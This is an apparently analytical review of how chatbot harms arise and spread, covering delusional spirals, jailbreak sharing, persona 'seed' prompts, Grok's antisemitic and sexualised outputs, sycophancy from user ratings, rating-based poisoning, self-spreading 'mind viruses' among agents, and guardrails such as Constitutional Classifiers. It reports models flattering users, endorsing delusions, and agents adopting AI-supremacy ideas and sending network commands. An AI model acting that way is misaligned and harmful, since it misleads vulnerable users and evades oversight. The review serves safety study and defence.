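The two findings about conversation length are compatible. Johnson and Huo asked whether a chatbot is more likely to produce undesirable content late in a conversation, after controlling for the content so far. If long conversations become dangerous because undesirable content builds up, controlling for that content would hide the effect. Their result means that extra messages don't add risk by themselves, but long conversations could still be more dangerous than short ones.

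Moore and colleagues also measured how much of a conversation followed a romantic message, comparing messages at the same relative position, such as the midpoint. But 100 messages follow the midpoint of a 200-message conversation, and only 50 follow the midpoint of a 100-message one. The result therefore mostly shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, people who talk for a long time may be more likely to become attached, or loneliness may lead to both.

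It is harder to tell how much the latest message matters. In Mehta and colleagues' model, the user's strong effect on the chatbot falls to 22% of its initial size after one more chatbot turn and to 5% after two. The chatbot's effect on itself fades more slowly, with 76% remaining after one turn and 58% after two, so the effects of several messages can add up. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier output had raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold.

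This fits Lu and colleagues' result in one respect, because the user's latest message matters far more than the user's earlier ones. The two results still differ on the chatbot's own words, which have the largest average influence in the Stanford logs. Lu and colleagues could predict a reply's position fairly well without using the chatbot's earlier replies.

This may be partly because the two outcomes are different. A chatbot can repeat a false theory in the calm tone of a helpful assistant, and its position on the Assistant Axis might hardly change. Lu and colleagues' conversations also had at most 15 turns, while the longest in the Stanford logs has 5,067 messages. The effect of the chatbot's own words may take more than 15 turns to build up.

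Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replaying donated conversations on an open model and deleting either the latest user message or the chatbot's earlier delusional replies. They could measure the model's position on the axis and whether its next reply endorses the delusion. If deleting the earlier replies changed the next reply's content but not the model's position, the two findings would be about different things. If it changed neither, the influence in the Stanford logs would probably come from persistent topics.

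### Clinical reports

Clinical reports can include information about the patient that chat logs lack. Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. According to Moore and colleagues, neither study analysed the patients' transcripts, so the studies offer little evidence about which replies caused harm.

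The Danish study included only people already in psychiatric care, and it could find a case only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and recorded it. It would miss people who never sought treatment or never mentioned a chatbot. It could also include patients whose illness involved a chatbot but was not caused or worsened by it. Delusions have incorporated new technology for at least a century; a 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires.

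### How common such cases are

The donated logs and clinical reports can't show how often these conversations end in harm, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went unreported or ended well. Nineteen cases could come from 1,000 people in similar circumstances or from ten million. Only the companies can count such conversations across all their users.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency, such as psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The estimates don't measure the chatbot's effect on users. Some of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received good advice.

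Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek things like emotional support, advice or companionship. In January 2026, its researchers reported checking about 1.5 million conversations for *disempowerment*, the risk that an exchange distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for it in fewer than one in 1,000.

This figure is a share of conversations and OpenAI's is a share of users, so they cannot be compared directly. If one conversation in 1,000 were severe, everybody had 20 conversations a week, and the severe ones were spread at random, about 2% of users would have at least one in a given week. The share of users would be far smaller if the same few people had most of them. The categories also differ, since a conversation can distort somebody's judgement without any sign of psychosis or suicidal intent.

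Automated counts of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose 0.07% of users are in an emergency, and a classifier flags all of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Nearly 60% of its flags would be wrong, and the estimated rate would be more than twice the true one. People who hide their intentions behind euphemisms would lower the estimate, because the classifier would miss them. Moore and colleagues recommend manual checks and open methods for this reason, and want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases as well as confirmed harm.

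Better counting would not show how many crises chatbots cause. For that, a company would have to compare groups of users who differ only in the chatbot they receive. For example, it could randomly assign users to two versions of a model and record signs of crisis in both groups over several months. A difference between the groups would measure the effect of one version relative to the other, including any crises that the better version prevented.

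## How harmful behaviour spreads from one user to others

A user who talks a chatbot into saying that Sydney is Australia's capital changes that conversation but not the model's weights. The exchange can affect another user only if something passes it on, for example when people copy the text, a chatbot takes in public posts, a company trains on users' ratings, or one AI agent sends a message to another.

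A behaviour keeps spreading only if each person who adopts it leads, on average, more than one other person to adopt it. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for disease. Suppose everyone who adopts a jailbreak prompt shows it to five new people, each of whom has a 30% chance of adopting it. Each adopter then produces an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new ones. At that rate, a single adopter leads to about 58 new adopters in the tenth round and about 170 over all ten rounds. If the chance of adoption is only 2%, each adopter produces an average of 0.1 new ones, and the prompt soon dies out.

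Even when each user who adopts a harmful prompt passes it on to more than one other person on average, the spread can end by chance. If each user has five contacts and a 30% chance of convincing each one, about one first user in six convinces nobody, and about 32% of chains eventually end. The calculation assumes that every contact is new to the prompt, so actual growth will be slower than calculated once many people have seen it.

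### Jailbreak prompts that people share

Finding a jailbreak that works can take a lot of trial and error, but anyone can paste the finished text into a new conversation.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how people shared jailbreaks during ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. About 9% of the prompts (1,405) were jailbreaks, which the researchers sorted into 131 clusters of similar texts that they call "communities".

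The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Users of 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine jailbreaks per account. One website let visitors vote on how well each jailbreak worked. Revision and voting both select for effective jailbreaks, because people keep and pass on the prompts that have worked for somebody.

Five of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues studied got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer forbidden questions about 95% of the time, and the oldest still worked after more than 240 days online. OpenAI could weaken every copy of a prompt at once by changing the model or its filters. On a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the jailbreaks they studied worked less than 10% of the time. But light rewording restored much of the effect of the strongest ones, so people could respond to OpenAI's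 changes by revising their prompts.

These figures count the available prompts, not the people who used them. Calculating how many new cases each case leads to would require knowing how many readers tried a prompt and passed it on. The data also end in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how many jailbreaks circulate today or how well they work on current models.

### Persona messages

People also pass on texts that they do not think of as attacks. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. The message only changed the context, although the chatbot then generated a claim that it had caused "emergent behavior". If the user posted the message online, it could change the context of a stranger's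 conversation in the same way.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes many people who did post such messages. Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for users who said they had "awakened" a being in their chatbot. The chatbots' personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, and users often published the texts for them. In Lopez's terms, a *seed* is a short prompt that people write to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. A *spore* is a record of one particular persona, which a user can load into a new chat or another company's model.

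When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, they brought out a similar persona about half the time. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reported that a single message revived the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that the character soon disappeared in OpenAI's reasoning models. These trials were informal, but they fit the Stanford example, and anyone with a chatbot account could repeat them.

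A seed that works on the model can still fail to spread among people. Suppose 1,000 people see a seed, 1% try it, it works for half of them, and 10% of those each share a seed with 1,000 new people. Each sharer then leads to an average of 0.5 new sharers, so the seed stops spreading. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases led to a "project", such as spreading seeds. If 30% shared seeds instead of 10%, each sharer would lead to 1.5 new ones, and the seed would spread. But some projects involve no seeds, and people who post about a persona in public are probably more likely than others to start a project, so the actual percentage who share seeds is unknown.

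How much copying took place is also uncertain. Everyone who used GPT-4o was talking to the same model, so an update could have led thousands of people to similar personas at the same time without contact between them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when many people in a town fall ill together, since they may have infected one another or drunk from the same well.

Lopez's timeline fits the shared-source explanation at least as well as it fits copying. She found almost no cases before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among GPT-4o users. She suspects that an update OpenAI released on 27 March caused the rise. Users often credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats, but OpenAI introduced that feature on 10 April, after the rise had begun. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for a few days. Some users were also upset to find that strangers had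 published insights the users had thought were their own, which suggests that similar texts had arisen separately.

In the comments, Lopez reports recording 115 cases and guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She worked alone, had no comparison group, and could find people only if they posted. Her post is good evidence that persona texts circulate, but not of what share of cases began with a copied one. A researcher could estimate this share by interviewing users, or by checking whether they had visited a page with seeds before their chatbot first took on the persona.

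Commenters also disputed the word "parasitic". Lopez uses it when a persona harms its user, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs, and she regards psychosis as the exception. One commenter replied that people who believe a chatbot is conscious and in distress have an ordinary reason to help it, so their behaviour looks more like misguided altruism. An account of the spread would then have to explain why people believe the claims. *Persona Parasitology*, a later response to Lopez, says the parasite comparison has so far been fairly descriptive and asks what it predicts. The number of new cases per case can be calculated without an answer, using only the number of people who see a text and the share who pass it on.

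Some users hope that their posts will enter the training data of future models, which depends on what developers choose to train on.

### Chatbots that answer in public

A user has to paste in a seed, but other people's posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, can enter the context of the chatbot Grok without this step. Grok replies to X users in public, and in July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Its developer, xAI, apologised a few days later and blamed outdated code that had been active for about 16 hours, not the underlying language model. xAI said the code made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones, and included instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

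If xAI's explanation is right, extremist users influenced what other people received from Grok while its weights stayed the same. Their words reached the context directly, and xAI's instructions, which are shared between users, told the model to match them. The explanation is plausible, since drift and sensitivity to context work the same way in experiments, but it comes from the company responsible, and outsiders can't test it by rerunning Grok with and without the faulty code. In a similar failure in March 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day of launch.

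Around January 2026, users on X replied to photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to edit the photographs into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Anyone who saw a result learned that the request worked and roughly how to phrase it, so the behaviour spread by example. Users did not need a long prompt or a persona, and the model did not need to learn anything from earlier requests. xAI restricted the feature after protests from the public and regulators.

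The timing and the visible replies suggest imitation, but some users probably had the idea independently or learned of it from the news. Measuring imitation would require knowing which users had seen an earlier result before making their first request, and only X has that information. A harmful reply in a public thread, unlike one in a private chat, also shows other users how to get one. Refusing the first few public requests should therefore prevent some later ones.

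### Ratings that change the model for everyone

A user can also affect other users by rating replies. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the company may use the ratings in later training, which also changes the replies given to people who never rated anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

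OpenAI trained the update with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

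For example, suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A truthful reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a reply that agrees with the user scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the truthful reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.50. If each counts for half, the agreeable reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes it more common. Users who know the capital have no reason to argue about it, so most ratings of such replies would come from people who are wrong.

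A general preference for agreement spreads by this route. The model can become more willing to agree with the next user about something else even if nobody's false belief about Sydney enters the training data. Earlier research also traced sycophancy partly to raters who rewarded agreement, but here the raters included the product's own customers.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. In a trial with a small number of users, the new version did well on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has become better at pleasing people will tend to do well on such measures. It also did well on automated tests, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

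OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The later account is more cautious about the cause and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had changed several things together, so its account can't isolate the effect of the ratings. Retraining the update without the rating signal would isolate it. The update also came about three weeks after the rise in persona cases that Lopez describes, so it can't have started that rise but may have added to it.

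ChatGPT got worse in April 2025 without anyone intending it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person with an ordinary account could make a model worse on purpose, using only prompts and ratings. They simulated a hostile user, mixed this user's ratings with a public set of ordinary preference data, and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the mixture. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the hostile user. The table shows how often the trained model chose or produced what the hostile user wanted.

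| What the hostile user promoted | Multiple-choice test | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only the model's abilities would have missed the tampering.

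The multiple-choice results exaggerate the danger to a chatbot's users, because the model only has to prefer one of two given answers. When it had to answer in its own words, its answers about the animal and the financial news still matched its earlier knowledge, even with 2,000 hostile examples among 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples among 10,000, the planted answer appeared in 16% of replies. Insecure code was easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write such code and only had to produce it more often, whereas a new fact has to displace existing knowledge. If so, a hostile user could more easily strengthen an existing bad habit, such as sycophancy, than teach a model a new falsehood.

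The number of hostile examples seemed to matter more than their share. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%. This doesn't establish that a few hundred ratings could corrupt a commercial product, because 100 hostile ratings among a company's ten million would be only one in 100,000. The company could also limit how much any account contributes, or combine the ratings with other signals, as OpenAI does. The training method matters too. With another common method, the paper reports rates of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers about the invented animal. These are much lower than in the main result, although the paper calls the effects comparable.

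### Agents that pass ideas to other agents

An AI agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by editing files or sending messages. When agents working for different people exchange messages, a harmful idea can spread between them without anyone copying a prompt or retraining a model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to act in ways that pass it on to other agents. To find effective ones, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite candidate messages and keep those that spread best.

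In one of their two settings, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers put an idea in one agent's system prompt, and that agent could influence the others only by messaging them. A judge model then read the notes each agent had saved for itself and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two were the dominance of one country over the rest and of AI over humans.

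The benign ideas spread more readily. In one trial, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and began to write software for translating whale calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Gemini agents that adopted it often wrote files to preserve it, and in one of 20 trials they even sent commands over the network. Few agents adopted any of the ideas when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

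To test whether an idea could travel further, the researchers set up a chain of short meetings. Two agents exchanged messages, and then the system erased their conversation and kept only their files. The newly infected agents then met fresh ones, for up to ten rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that if the chance of infection at each meeting is p, an idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, because each infected agent then infects more than one other on average. A 30% chance requires four contacts, and a 2% chance requires more than 50.

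The chance of passing an idea on depended heavily on where an agent stored it. In tests with messages that told agents to do something, such as create a file with an advertisement, most infected agents copied the message into a file that the system adds to the system prompt. These agents infected the next one in 55% of meetings, so each would need only two contacts to keep the message spreading. Agents that saved it in another file succeeded in only 17% of meetings, so each would need six contacts. In 68% of their meetings, these agents did not pass the message on at all.

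Ideas also changed as agents retold them. A message about the rights of AI systems lost the part about rights and became a promise to treat the next agent as real, which spread just as well. A harmful idea can therefore start a long chain of retellings but lose its harmful content along the way, although wording that agents copied exactly lasted longer.

Newer or stronger models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain, where it deleted the message from its own instructions and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well. But GPT-5.4, which had not adopted AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that resists an extreme ideology can evidently still follow a request that looks like routine maintenance. The comparison puts Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash at a disadvantage,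 because the researchers developed most of their messages against those two models. Some of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A short warning reduced infections by more than any difference between models. The researchers added a paragraph to the target agent's instructions about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", and infections almost stopped. They searched for new messages that could overcome the warning and found none. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its file. If a warning cut the chance of infection from 55% to 1%, each agent would need more than 100 contacts, instead of two, to sustain the spread. However, the search method was simple, and the researchers encourage others to try stronger attacks.

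Agents with no task or defined character were the most susceptible. Infected agents with coding work often returned to it and never passed the message on. Agents also became more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network. For both reasons, the experiments' main figures are a poor guide to how busy agents behave in ordinary use.

The experiments also showed that models readily produce certain themes when they write about ideas that spread, so different Reddit users could have received very similar personas without copying them from one another. Many of the mind viruses contained the themes that Lopez had found, such as consciousness, persistence and resonance. The researchers had expected that these themes might have survived because they helped the messages spread, but the model that wrote the messages used the theme of consciousness and persistence in 96% of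 its first drafts, compared with 99% of the successful messages. When the researchers removed hints of the theme from their request, 53% of the drafts still contained it. Other models had similar habits. Removing the themes made the harmful messages less effective on average, so the themes may still help a persona spread once it exists.

Harmful behaviour can spread between AI assistants that never interact directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated attacks that persisted in one assistant's memory and spread to other people's assistants through the documents their users exchanged. In larger simulations, the attacks reached 60–80% of the assistants.

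Evidence from outside the laboratory is more reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of members at its peak. They found several attempts to start a mind virus but no sign that any had spread very successfully. In a local copy of the network, they also failed to find a message that spread well between agents through posts alone, because unrelated posts diluted the messages and the agents were warier. They point out that an attacker could instead flood such a site with posts, since every agent can read them.

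A self-spreading message would be more useful to an attacker targeting a company, where an agent that handles outside requests may be several steps away from one with access to valuable files. It would also be hard to remove, because the company would have to reset most of the infected agents at the same time. Any it missed could infect the others again.

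## How much guardrails prevent

When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning to agents' instructions, harmful ideas almost stopped spreading among the agents. Commercial chatbots combine such instructions with other guardrails. The guardrails apply to a message in roughly this order: account and age checks, the system prompt, a filter on the user's input, the model's own refusal training, a filter on its output, monitoring of the whole conversation, and measures such as ending the chat or alerting someone.

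Suppose a school-quiz service wants to stop its chatbot from giving Sydney as Australia's capital. A filter can easily block a message that asks for this outright. It is harder to stop a user who starts by asking about Australia's largest city and builds toward the wrong answer over several messages, because each message looks harmless on its own and the user's intent is clear only from the whole sequence.

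### Before the model writes anything

An account check depends on who the user appears to be, not on the message. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, ChatGPT applies stronger safeguards on subjects such as graphic violence, self-harm and sexual roleplay when the company's system estimates that a user is under 18. Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break during long use, which could interrupt the sessions in which drift builds up.

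OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour and now keeps revising the estimate, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through a verification company, but teenagers mistaken for adults have little reason to report the error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for adults placed in the teen version by mistake. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists age prediction among the product's weak points. Even a correct estimate does not guarantee a teenager's safety, since Common Sense Media's audit rated the teen version an unacceptable risk.

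The system prompt applies to every conversation, and a company can change it within hours, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when GPT-4o became too flattering. But it is only part of the text the model responds to, and what the user and the model write afterwards can weaken its effect. In Wolf and colleagues' test on Llama 2, a system prompt delayed bad behaviour by about one sentence.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API, where the app's hidden instructions do not apply. According to its notes on individual conversations, GPT-4o presented itself as conscious in both settings, so the app's instructions did not reliably prevent this. Through the API, GPT-5 calmed one user but kept entertaining another's ideas. These are single observations, and the app differs from the API in more than its hidden instructions.

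An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the user's text before the chatbot answers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, along with lists of known abuse material from partner organisations. The lists can only match material already on them, while classifiers can recognise new material. But classifiers make mistakes, and a question about Australia's largest city contains nothing for them to flag.

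### Refusal training and output filters

If the message passes the filter, the model's refusal training is the next safeguard. The model processes the whole context, so it can in principle connect the prankster's third question with the first. But a long context can make the model less likely to refuse.

Better training can make a large difference. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update reduced replies falling short of the company's standards by 65–80%. If 10% of replies had fallen short before, 2–3.5% still would. OpenAI set the standard and measured the result itself, and an overall percentage could hide weaker results in the longest conversations. The Russian news report *В OpenAI поделились, как следят за незаконным общением с ChatGPT* (Ferra.ru, October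 2025) states that OpenAI acknowledges that safety can decline in long sessions and is working on the problem.

Guardrails did less well in tests by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, in which ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. These figures emerged at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. They are reported second-hand in *Southport Inquiry*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, and any such rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose.

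An output filter checks the reply, so it can catch harmful text however the user obtained it. But its makers have to define in advance what counts as harmful. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot replies linked to delusions, includes a conversation in which a user told xAI's Grok 4 that a remembered event involving a car had not happened and asked whether something had implanted the memory. Grok agreed that the memory was an implant, placed "at the threshold between dimensions". The reply mentions no weapon, drug or threat, so a filter for dangerous instructions would let it through.

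Such replies are hard for people to judge too. One reader quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, then noticed on closer reading that the elaborate language only repeated the same content. Another reply redirected the user and supported the delusion in the same sentence. A filter that can only pass or block a whole reply would have to let the support through or block the redirection with it. Activation capping would act earlier, while the model is generating the reply, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on open models.

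### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public tests of filters come from Anthropic and concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but block helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each category, and the researchers used them to train an input filter and an output filter. The output filter estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful and can stop the reply partway.

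The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in a field. They spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, by the paper's estimate. The participants extracted some harmful information, but none got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

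That prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts that it had not encountered in training:

- The protected system refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without the filters.
- Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.
- The cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

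The filters thus stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model alone would not have refused. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the stricter prototype, while the low rate of extra refusals comes from the later version. The paper doesn't show that a single system both resisted such attacks and added few refusals.

A 95% refusal rate also protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one version of an idea will often block the next, and a method that gets through once may keep working. The software around the filter can also fail. In the prototype test, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

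*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) addressed a more basic weakness. The earlier output filter examined replies without the conversation that led to them, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in light of the question. An *exchange classifier* assesses the conversation and the reply together. It made the system harder to defeat but increased the filters' computation by half, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to it.

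In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, which estimates the probability of harm from the model's own activations:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

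Training such a probe is difficult because a harmful reply may have a harmless opening. Suppose two replies begin identically and only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give their shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight token t by

exp(zₜ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

where zₜ is the probe's score, w · a + b, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If the opening scores −3 and a later passage 2, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the passage 99.3%. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless and react when the reply turns. The averaging prevents one odd word from triggering it.

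The table compares four systems that people attacked under similar rules. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Cost of the filters (2025 design = 100%) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
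| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in computation. The probe passed only 5.5% of Claude's traffic to the second check, which blocked about one in 110 of those exchanges. The new design accounts for less of the drop in refusals than the 0.38% rate from 2025 suggests, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

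The evidence that the newer systems are harder to defeat is weaker. If the final version were no harder to defeat than the 2025 design, testers would still have found one flaw or none in this many attempts about 15% of the time. Testers found eight flaws in the three newer systems together in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce such a difference from the 2025 design about one time in 20. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, although testers usually try many variations of one idea. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

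The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Participants in the two-stage version's own bounty programme didn't find one either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty test therefore gives a minimum estimate of what skilled attackers can do. All of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their results cover a few subjects that are comparatively easy to define, so they provide little evidence about filters for flattery, delusions or emotional dependence.

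### How false alarms depend on rarity

A filter can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 105 for each harmful one it catches. In general, the ratio is

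(1 − p) f / (p c)

where p is the share of conversations that are harmful, f the share of harmless ones that the filter flags, and c the share of harmful ones that it catches. The table keeps c at 95%.

| Share that is harmful | Harmless cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged for each harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 1% | 7 |
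| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 526 |

The second row uses the refusal rate of Anthropic's final version as an upper limit on how often it flags wrongly. The third row matches OpenAI's estimate, reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Even at that rate, a filter with these error rates would wrongly flag about eight million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The last row could represent something as rare as planning a massacre.

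The acceptable ratio of false alarms to correct flags depends on what happens after a flag. Seven false alarms for every correct flag do little damage if ChatGPT only adds a hotline number to its reply, but would be hard to defend if police visit the user's home each time. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the filter reacts, but the filter will then miss more harmful conversations. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the provider needs a better filter or more information.

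Small error rates also add up for frequent users. If every question has the same 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, someone who asks 1,000 questions has a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal. In practice, wrong refusals probably fall mostly on people whose work is close to the blocked subjects, such as chemists and epidemiologists.

### When each message looks harmless

Monitoring a whole conversation gives a filter more information. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and each message is twice as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. The probability of harm is about 0.02% after one message, 9% after ten and 62% after 14. Weak evidence accumulates the same way in Wolf and colleagues' mixture model, but in monitoring it helps the provider.

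The calculation assumes that every message adds new evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A novelist writing about a school shooting might send 14 messages much like a would-be attacker's. If harmless users often send the same sequence, the later messages hardly change the odds.

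A harmful pattern can also take weeks to form. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A filter that blocks drug advice might have caught the reply about ketamine, but catching the rest would have required a monitor that tracked his beliefs across conversations.

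It is unclear whether current monitors can do this. Exchange classifiers assess each reply in the context of its conversation, but Cunningham and colleagues limited the text in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, and Allan Brooks's transcripts ran to more than a million words. Ferra.ru reports that OpenAI's monitoring examines patterns in malicious users' behaviour rather than single requests. A person who believes a delusion may not resemble such a user.

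Under OpenAI's latest plans, ChatGPT will consider recent chats as well as the current one, and will be more cautious about sharing information that someone could misuse if these chats show warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny points out that the company has not defined these signs, and quotes it as still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably". Detecting warning signs also helps only if it leads to action. OpenAI's own tools could flag many of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but he saw no sign that anyone had stepped in.

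### Ending the chat or telling someone

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears to fixate on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account. Ending the chat also clears the accumulated context, which another refusal would leave in place. Some of that context can still carry over if the product stores notes about earlier chats or the user pastes the old text into a new chat.

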